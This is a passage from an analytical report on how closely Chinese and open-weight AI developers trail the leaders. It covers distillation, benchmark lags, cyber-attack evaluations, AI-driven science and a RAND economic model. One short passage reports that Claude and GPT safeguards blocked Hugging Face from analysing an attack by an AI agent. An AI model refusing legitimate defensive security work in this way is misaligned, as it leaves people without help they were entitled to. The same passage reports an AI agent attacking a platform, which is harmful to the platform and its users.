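Compute and staffing may also help explain why Chinese developers keep up. Brand and Lambert think these companies have much more compute than they had for their previous models, partly from Chinese chips and partly from restricted American ones. The companies also have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research. Brand describes teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who all work on a single model.

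Brand suggests a much more informative experiment. A developer would train two copies of the same model identically, except that one would learn from the latest Claude and the other from an open model two generations older. After both had gone through the same reinforcement learning, the difference between them would show how much access to the better teacher had helped. The difference might be small, since Lambert says that researchers who compare teachers have not found the strongest model to be the best teacher, and that nobody knows why. Brand doubts that any Chinese developer will publish such an experiment, because the developer would have to reveal how it got the data.

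SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation. Changes in access would be more informative. If American companies managed to cut off a Chinese developer completely, Anthropic's view would be supported if the developer's lag grew from 6–9 months to 12–18 months over the following year, and Beren's if the lag stayed the same. Beren's view would also be supported if a follower matched a model whose answers it had never been able to see, provided that it had not learned from another company's similar model.

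### Whether an imitator can overtake

Copying can bring a follower close to the leader much more easily than it can put the follower ahead, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. A Moonshot AI engineer told Lambert that it helps the company to be only trying to catch up rather than push the frontier.

Suppose again that a leader gains five points a month on a 100-point test, and that a follower needs one month to collect answers from the leader's newest model and three months to train on them. Even if the follower copies perfectly, its new model only matches the one the leader had four months earlier. The leader has gained 20 points since then, and repeating the process doesn't narrow the gap. The follower catches up only if its own research adds 20 points to what it copied.

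However, a student model can surpass its teacher. Interconnects says Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes this largely to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from Opus and being able to improve it quickly. Anthropic owned both models and had plenty of compute, so this doesn't show that a rival with fewer resources could do the same. Cursor's Composer 2 is closer to such a case, since it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own coding test, but Cursor was aiming at only one kind of task.

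Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap for the leading Chinese developer may be smaller, at about 3.5 to 1 by Parrack's estimate, and a several-fold saving from distillation could cover most of that. But the saving applies only to what the leader has already done. After catching up, the follower has to find new ideas with 3.5 times less compute and would probably fall behind again.

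Imitation still makes overtaking more likely, though indirectly. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation can also give a follower a better starting point for its next models. A follower that is four months behind needs a much smaller breakthrough to pass the leader than one that is two years behind. Open weights bring many followers within months of the leader. If ten developers are just behind the leader and each has an independent 5% chance per year of finding an idea that takes it past, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 40%. The leader could then imitate the new idea and, with more compute, might soon be ahead again.

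### When leaders withhold their best models

If a leader keeps each new model to itself for six months, the follower in the example is ten months behind instead of four. But the leader loses income and may gain very little, because a follower that can't use Anthropic's best model can learn from OpenAI's if that is about as good. According to Interconnects, no leading developer is likely to stop selling general access to its models.

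Leaders can also keep a stronger model for internal use, train a weaker one on its outputs, and sell the weaker one. Followers then have only the weaker model to learn from, which makes distillation less useful to them but doesn't stop it. In its June letter, Anthropic described distillation as a way for China to reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic had given that model to only a few dozen organisations, so Alibaba presumably used weaker versions of Claude.

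Brand expects the best models to become less accessible, while abilities just behind the frontier become cheap and common. Ordinary customers would then be among the companies that lose access. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with Claude and GPT models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it had to use GLM, a less capable Chinese open model.

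China could withhold its models as well. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they had announced no final policy. Western products built on Chinese models would keep working but would no longer improve with each new release.

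## How long leads have lasted so far

Other developers have matched each of the best-known AI results of recent years, usually within months. In the three most recent cases below, a model that reached the same capability threshold became available to download about four months later. In the last two of these cases, the first mover's closest competitor caught up in 2 and 16 days, respectively.

### Four thresholds

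The table gives public release dates, with two exceptions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on the date shown but gave it only to selected organisations. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, the table gives announcement dates because both American systems were unreleased.

| Threshold | First mover | Second mover | First open-weight match | Months to second mover | Months to open weights |
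|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance of GPT-4 | OpenAI, GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | Google, Gemini Ultra, February 8, 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 405B, July 23, 2024 | 10.9 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning at the level of o1 | OpenAI, o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek, R1, January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad | OpenAI, experimental model, July 19, 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini Deep Think, July 21, 2025 | DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath-V2, November 27, 2025 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
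| AISI's 32-step network attack | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3, July 27, 2026 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

The first row is the least certain, because there is no agreed threshold for matching a model's general performance. Google reported that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, but others might count a later model as the first to match it. Llama 3.1 405B had certainly caught up with GPT-4 by July 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a closed model had first reached Llama's score only 71 days earlier. An earlier open model may have passed GPT-4, so 16 months is an upper limit on GPT-4's lead over open models.

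The other rows also depend on how each comparison was made. DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released less than seven weeks earlier, rather than with the preview. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved the 2025 Olympiad problems four months after they became public, which is an easier test than the contest itself. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in only one of ten attempts.

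Leads shorten sharply after the first row partly because the thresholds differ. A follower had to be good at almost everything to match GPT-4, but could reach the later thresholds by being good at one kind of task. The table also includes only thresholds that followers have since reached, which makes leads look shorter than they are. For example, it leaves out the most serious attacks in ExploitBench, which Kimi K3 could not carry out.

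### Whether the same developer is first again

OpenAI was first to reach the first three thresholds, and Anthropic was first to reach the fourth. So in two cases out of three, the company that was first at one threshold was also first at the next. This is weak evidence that being first carries over, because if three equally good companies each had a one-in-three chance at every threshold, there would be at least two repeats about a quarter of the time. OpenAI also beat Google to the third threshold by just two days, and Google had waited for the contest's organisers to grade its answers. If Google had announced first, there would have been only one repeat.

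The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, neither of which is in the table, announced perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

Anthropic repeated its success within one domain. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to do so. But because these were two versions of one model, their results are closer to a single lead than to two.

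Google took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. OpenAI took it back on December 11, Google regained it on February 19, 2026, and OpenAI was ahead again on March 5. Google's two leads lasted 23 and 14 days. The margins of error overlapped each time, so the two companies may well have been level throughout.

The first mover's country has been much more stable than the company. All four first movers in the table are American, and Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Knowing who was first at one threshold would therefore have let someone predict the next first mover's country quite well, but not the company. This pattern fits the view that leads come mostly from chips and money, which several American companies have in similar amounts.

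### Averages over many benchmarks

Four thresholds are a small sample, so researchers also estimate lags from many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI did this for open-weight models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the open model with the highest ECI and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date was the lag for that day, and the average lag was four months.

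Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open model, on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. No better open model appeared in the following weeks, and by May 28 the lag had grown to just over six months. Estimates of the lag differ partly because a lag measured on release day is shorter than an average over all days.

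The example treats any higher score as better, but Epoch AI's headline figure uses a more lenient rule. Epoch AI randomly redraws its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws, though a model that comes out ahead so rarely is very probably the weaker one. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months, which is probably a better guide to how far apart the models are. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

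Epoch AI found a longer average lag for Chinese models, which trailed American models by seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For this estimate, Epoch AI counted models as equal if their scores were within one point. The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch AI's newer data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, nine months after o3, scores higher than o3.

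Epoch AI's average lag for open models over almost the same years was only three months, which is odd because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. The lenient rule probably explains part of the difference. Meta's Llama models probably explain much of the rest, because they were American, open and often ahead of the Chinese models in 2023 and 2024.

### Whether leads are getting shorter

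Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one developer finds something new and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did and catch up. In the paper's tests, which compared each era's models on benchmarks from that era, the time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved from one era to the next.

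The pattern rests on only two halvings across three eras, and the researchers chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. By the time others match the first model of an era, the frontier has usually moved on, so matching that model is different from catching up. The average lag that Epoch AI reports for open models rose slightly instead of halving, from three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

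A gap can reopen within months. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index when it came out in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged that the model was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now". METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. If so, a follower four months behind Anthropic today is as far behind in capability as one that was eight months behind before October 2025.

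### Lags in hacking

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, based on two kinds of tests. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI gave every model five attempts at each task. The open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

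The lag was longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got as far in the 32-step attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, sees the difference as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well. Clark's company, Anthropic, competes with the developers of those models.

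AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. It is not clear that the gap has narrowed since. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag. In UK AISI's tests, it matched Claude Mythos 5, which was only four to five months older.

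### Private and public tests

Followers tend to look closer to the leaders on tests with public questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly.

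Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, and V4 Pro was well behind on both. It scored 44% on CAISI's program-translation test, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, and 46% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 63%. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%.

Developers of open models may have trained on public questions, or on exercises much like them. But V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges, 32% to 46%, so that can't be the whole explanation. It did badly on hard tasks with many steps, whether or not the questions were secret. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low because of the difference between private and public benchmarks.

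Eight months was a large difference by CAISI's measure. GPT-5.5, released the same month as V4 Pro, would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI's next assessment found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

### Six lags for one model

Before Kimi K3 came out, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. After its release, analysts gave very different estimates of how far behind it was.

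| Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| One completion of the 32-step attack | 3.3 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated) | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| Overall judgement | at least 4, probably 6 | thezvi |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | more than 7 | scaling01 |

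Raschka counts from the release of the weights on July 27, while the dated comparisons in the other rows start from the announcement on July 16, but this explains less than half a month of the spread. Most of the spread comes from what each measure includes. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. The ECI gives more weight to difficult problems, and Kimi K3 was weak on those.

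The ECI gives a range because Kimi K3's estimated score lies between those of two earlier models. Kimi K3 was released 5.3 months after the weaker one, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 5), and 4.4 months after the stronger one, GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5).

### Forecasts of when followers will catch up

The lags above are all backward-looking, but scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag, the time Chinese developers would need to match Claude Mythos Preview, whose ECI is probably about 161. Extending the trend for the best Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The separate trends for Moonshot AI and Z.ai both gave late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement. These lags are about twice as long as the backward-looking one because the two companies were gaining 14 to 16 points a year, while Anthropic was gaining 25.

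Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures based on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The horizon of closed models was 1.74 times as long as that of open models, but it was doubling every 5.5 months, compared with every 3.9 months for open models. At those rates, open models would need less time to gain a factor of 1.74 (the forward-looking lag) than closed models took (the backward-looking lag).

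$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months} \qquad 3.9 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 3.1 \text{ months}$$

If both of Mozilla's trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. Chinese models would never overtake American ones if scaling01's trends continued. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, because both extend short trends that one new model could change. Mozilla also promotes open software, which may bias its forecast.

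The first evidence suggests that scaling01's forecast was slightly too pessimistic about Moonshot AI. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, the model was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by Raschka's measure. scaling01 had put Fable 5 only about a point below Mythos Preview on the ECI. But Raschka used a different index, on which Kimi K3 had also looked closer to the frontier than it did on the ECI, so we would need an ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro to check the forecast properly.

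### Reliability and effort

Kimi K3 succeeded at the network attack in one of its ten attempts. If the threshold were success in at least half of attempts, Kimi K3 would not have reached it, and the lead would have lasted longer than 3.6 months. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Average progress depends less on luck. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, only slightly more than the 16 averaged in AISI's April tests by Opus 4.6, which was more than five months older. Irregular concluded from its own tests that the remaining gap was more in reliability and efficiency over long operations than in knowledge of hacking.

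Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into a model. AISI did not look for the prompts and settings that would get the most out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Tests that give each model the same number of tokens also don't account for price. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so the same budget covers about 45 runs of V4 Pro for each run of Opus 4.5. The extra attempts shorten the effective lag when an attacker can safely retry, but not when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

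### The lag in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3. If its lag is longer on the ECI by as much as Kimi K3's was, it was about four months behind at release and five by December.

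The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag of open models would have been six months instead of three if Chinese companies had kept their models closed. The short lag depends on those companies continuing to publish their weights.

### Unreleased models

All these estimates are based on released or announced models, so they leave out the time a developer keeps a model to itself. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower matches it in October. The lag measured from public releases is three months, but the leader was nine months ahead.

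According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement. They may not have had exactly the version that was announced. If they did, the open-weight lag on the network attack was five months when counted from February 24, rather than 3.6.

If leaders always held their models back for the same length of time, the measured lag would be wrong by a constant amount, but its trend would still be right. If they start holding models back for longer, followers will seem to catch up even when they don't. scaling01 thinks this is the most likely reason Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier.

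Leaders may now be holding back more than ever. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Holding models back affects forward-looking lags most, because outsiders don't know what level a follower has to reach. The backward-looking lag is off only by how long the leader held back the model that the follower has matched. Outsiders could correct for this if developers published the date their staff first used each model.

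## Turning a lead in AI into a lead in science

A developer that is only a few months ahead in AI can get a scientific result that nobody else has. In September 2026, OpenAI used a model it had not yet released to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. To gain an advantage from such a result, a developer has to find it, check it, test it experimentally if it is about the physical world, and keep rivals from using it. A better model helps a lot with finding results but hardly at all with keeping rivals from using them.

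### Finding and checking results

About 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once and wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, those tokens would cost a customer $1.3 million, far more than most mathematicians could spend on one problem.

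Other research problems are much cheaper to solve. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which anyone can use, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each. On well-defined calculations like these, a company with a stronger unreleased model has little advantage over a physicist using a public one.

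Computers can do much of the checking in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a program can verify every step. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published on October 6, about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But Lean verifies only the theorem stated in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena recommends several tests before anyone trusts Lean code written by AI, and noted in November that nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

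In most other fields, checking takes up scientists' time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. In an OpenAI survey of 251 scientists, described in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), respondents estimated coding would take almost three times as long without AI, but about 45% said the time they spent checking and correcting its answers limited its value. The time savings may be too high, since they are the scientists' own estimates and Google and OpenAI ran the surveys. The backlog is more believable, because AI companies have no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

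### Laboratories, instruments and trials

AI has helped scientists much less with lab work than with desk work, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. This limits how much a better model can speed up a whole project.

Suppose a project takes six months of reading, calculation and writing, and four months of experiments. If the leader's AI makes the desk work four times as fast, the project takes 5.5 months instead of ten. A follower whose AI makes it only three times as fast needs six months, so the better model saves two weeks. If the follower's laboratories work twice as fast as the leader's, the follower finishes in four months. The leader could still finish first if its AI were much better at choosing experiments. If the leader needed only half as many experiments, it would finish in 3.5 months.

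The country with the best AI may not have the best instruments. For example, the leading AI companies are American, but the most powerful particle accelerator belongs to CERN, a European organisation. For some questions, nobody has a good enough instrument. 任 (2026), in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, writes that AI can produce consistent theories of quantum gravity, but that testing them would take machines far beyond present technology. AI has not yet led to a major discovery in physics.

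Materials science has a similar bottleneck. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) reports that AI has predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. Finding that many would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. But a laboratory still has to make a compound before anyone can build armour or a battery from it. New drugs take even longer, because doctors have to test them on patients and wait for the results.

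### What OpenAI kept from the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists have long used it through approximations, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory makes mathematical sense. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. This is the first half of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

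OpenAI may not have been far ahead. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), the mathematician Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were using AI on the same problem. By OpenAI's timeline, it reached its result before the two posted their unfinished work online.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee decided to check the proof before publishing it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests. After complaints about the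 delay, the committee published all the remaining material on November 25.

Everyone had the proof within 30 days of the announcement. OpenAI could have done little with it in the meantime, since physicists already had approximations that worked. Anthropic or anyone else can now use the proof's methods to work on the other half of the prize problem. OpenAI doesn't seem to have a head start in understanding the proof either. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes such manuscripts as a kind of raw research data and asks outside experts to make sense of them.

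Publishing the Yang–Mills proof turned very little of OpenAI's lead in AI into a lead in physics. The company kept the credit for being first, which may help it attract customers and researchers. It also kept the AI system that found the proof and could use it on the next problem, but it had that advantage before the proof.

### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs tried to keep more for themselves when they announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, the new model could predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. The developers described their method in the journal *Nature* but did not release the code or weights. Other scientists could use the model only through a website, with a daily limit and no commercial use.

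The first strong reproduction of AlphaFold 3 took four months. In September 2024 the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and tested it on PoseBusters, a benchmark in which a prediction counts as correct if it places a drug-like molecule within two ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its true position. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77%, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The difference is too small to show that Chai-1 was better, but Chai-1 had clearly caught up on this test.

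In November 2024 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and let academics apply for the weights. The terms of use, which *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) dates to that month, still prohibited commercial use. This restriction soon mattered less, because researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 the same month under a licence that allowed commercial use. The Chinese company ByteDance followed with Protenix in January 2025.

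Boltz-2, a follower from 2025, goes further by also predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, which drug developers need to know. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) lists two more open projects, OpenFold3-preview from 2025 and OpenDDE from 2026. ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in February 2026. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance says it is the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across a range of benchmarks with the same training-data cutoff, a similar size and the same computation per prediction. By that stricter standard, AlphaFold 3's lead lasted 21 months instead of four.

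Reproducing AlphaFold 3 was easier than matching a frontier language model. The paper explained the method, and most of the training data came from a public database of protein structures. The model was also small. Protenix-v1, a reproduction, has 368 million parameters, while the language model Kimi K3 has over 7,000 times as many. A developer with too few chips to train a frontier language model might therefore still be able to lead in a specialised model of this kind.

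Four months, or even 21, is short compared with the roughly ten years it takes to develop a drug. But a drug company that uses the time to find a promising molecule can patent it, and a patent can keep others from selling that molecule for 20 years. A short lead in AI could therefore become a long commercial one. OpenAI couldn't do this with the Yang–Mills proof, because nobody can patent a theorem.

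### Results a state would keep secret

Secrecy can protect results that a patent can't. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by studying how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. Academic cryptographers didn't publish the method until around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM researchers, explained in 1994 that the company had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency, because publication would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography. That lead lasted about 16 years, probably in part because few outsiders knew it existed.

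AI could make such discoveries much cheaper. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is easy, but finding 89 and 97 from 8,633 is harder, and with primes hundreds of digits long, that difficulty keeps messages secret. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, compare two ways to search for a faster factoring method. A team of six experts might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars.

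At $300 per thousand, each AI attempt costs 30 cents, so it is better value than the experts' idea even if it is a million times less likely to succeed. This calculation works only where answers are easy to check, as they are in factoring. It also treats the attempts as independent, but a thousand attempts by the same model may all miss the same thing.

A six-month lead in AI could matter far more in secret codebreaking than in published mathematics. Suppose one country finds a fast way to factor large numbers six months before its rival does. If it publishes the method, everyone can start replacing the ciphers that the method breaks. If it keeps the method secret, it can read new messages for six months, as well as old ones it intercepted and stored years ago. The rival can't respond until it finds the method itself or suspects that someone else has.

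A country can break ciphers for years without showing anyone how, but new materials are harder to hide once an army uses them. A rival that captures a piece of armour can analyse what it is made of, though it may still not know how to make the material.

Even a rumour can shorten a secret lead, because a competitor with enough compute may need to know little more than which problem to try. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked privately on problems related to Navier–Stokes for about a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They obtained important results on simpler fluid equations on August 15, 2026, and had a computer-checked proof a week later. OpenAI says it started work on September 1 after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. It had its own proof of the Navier–Stokes result by September 5.

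Outsiders can't tell how often states make secret discoveries with AI. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority, but they pointed out that other countries would hide one. They want American national laboratories to run their own large searches to find out what is possible. Their laboratory would benefit from the funding, but it is hard to see how else a government could learn what a rival might have found.

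The best models belong to companies, which often prefer to publish. On the same day as the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was a widely used assumption about how hard certain logical problems are for any computer, and cryptography depends on related assumptions. A government that wanted to keep a result like this secret would have to reach the company before it announced the result.

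### Who makes discoveries with AI

The most famous AI-assisted results of 2026 came from the companies with the best models, both of them American. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and half of the Yang–Mills problem, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. But these companies choose famous problems and have good reason to advertise their successes, so a list of famous results makes discovery look more concentrated than it is.

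Scientists elsewhere get useful results from the models these companies sell. In September 2026 an anonymous user proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture with GPT-6 Astra, according to Yicai's *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想* (2026). Kagan-Kans reports that a Turkish physicist had Claude Opus 5.5 reproduce the core of a doctoral thesis in ten hours, when the original had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. 任 writes that submissions of papers in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30% in 2026, compared with at most 8% a year over the previous 20 years. That suggests many physicists now use AI, though it doesn't show that they are discovering more.

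AI companies also give scientists free access to their models. In November, OpenAI offered its frontier models to 200,000 researchers around the world, according to the company's *Science* page. American companies thus share part of their lead with scientists in other countries, although the companies or the US government could end that access.

Employees of the leading companies can still use the newest models first. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that OpenAI ignored its own mathematical advisers, who had said that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. If companies followed that advice, outside mathematicians could try each new model on famous problems at the same time as its developer.

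For most scientists, a few months' difference between models probably matters much less. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. A slightly older model can do much of that work. Scientists also rely on specialised models for predictions and data in their own fields. Codreanu and colleagues counted over 2,600 of these, so a country that trails in general AI can still have the best model for a particular science.

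## Turning a lead in AI into economic dominance

A lead in AI could make a country richer, which would let it buy more chips and use AI in more of its factories and offices. If using more AI also helps it build better AI, even a short lead could keep growing. But rivals might copy the technology before the leader gets far ahead, as they did with Britain's industrial machinery.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to work out when each of these happens. The report defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term refers only to wealth, so a country with such an advantage might still be unable to make others obey it.

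### The gaps in RAND's model

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap $x$ is the difference in how much a given amount of labour, human or AI, produces. The deployment gap $z$ is the difference in how much labour each economy has, counting AI systems as workers. The hardware gap $h$ is the difference in the chips, data centers and energy available to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two economies are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

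Suppose an AI worker does as much as four people. If the leader has one AI worker for every person and the follower has one for every four people, the leader has the equivalent of five workers per person and the follower has two. The deployment gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 2.5, or about 0.9.

The income gap $y$ depends on technology, deployment and the gap $k$ in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

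$$y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)$$

If the leader has twice the follower's technology and twice its labour, but the same capital, it is about 2.6 times as rich. Its higher productivity then attracts investment, and once capital has adjusted, the income gap is $x + z$ and the leader is four times as rich.

The leader begins with a head start. When that ends, the gaps change at these rates per year:

$$\text{change in } x = \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

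$$\text{change in } z = \lambda_z z + \rho x - \tau \max(z - h, 0)$$

$$\text{change in } h = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

Each $\lambda$ (lambda) describes what a gap does when left alone. It is usually negative, because followers imitate and invest. At −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. The other terms connect the gaps:

- $\beta$ (beta) is learning from use, the rate at which running more AI improves the technology.
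- $\rho$ (rho) is the rate at which better technology leads to more use.
- $\tau$ (tau) is a brake on deployment when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows.
- $\mu$ (mu) is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware.

### When learning from use outruns imitation

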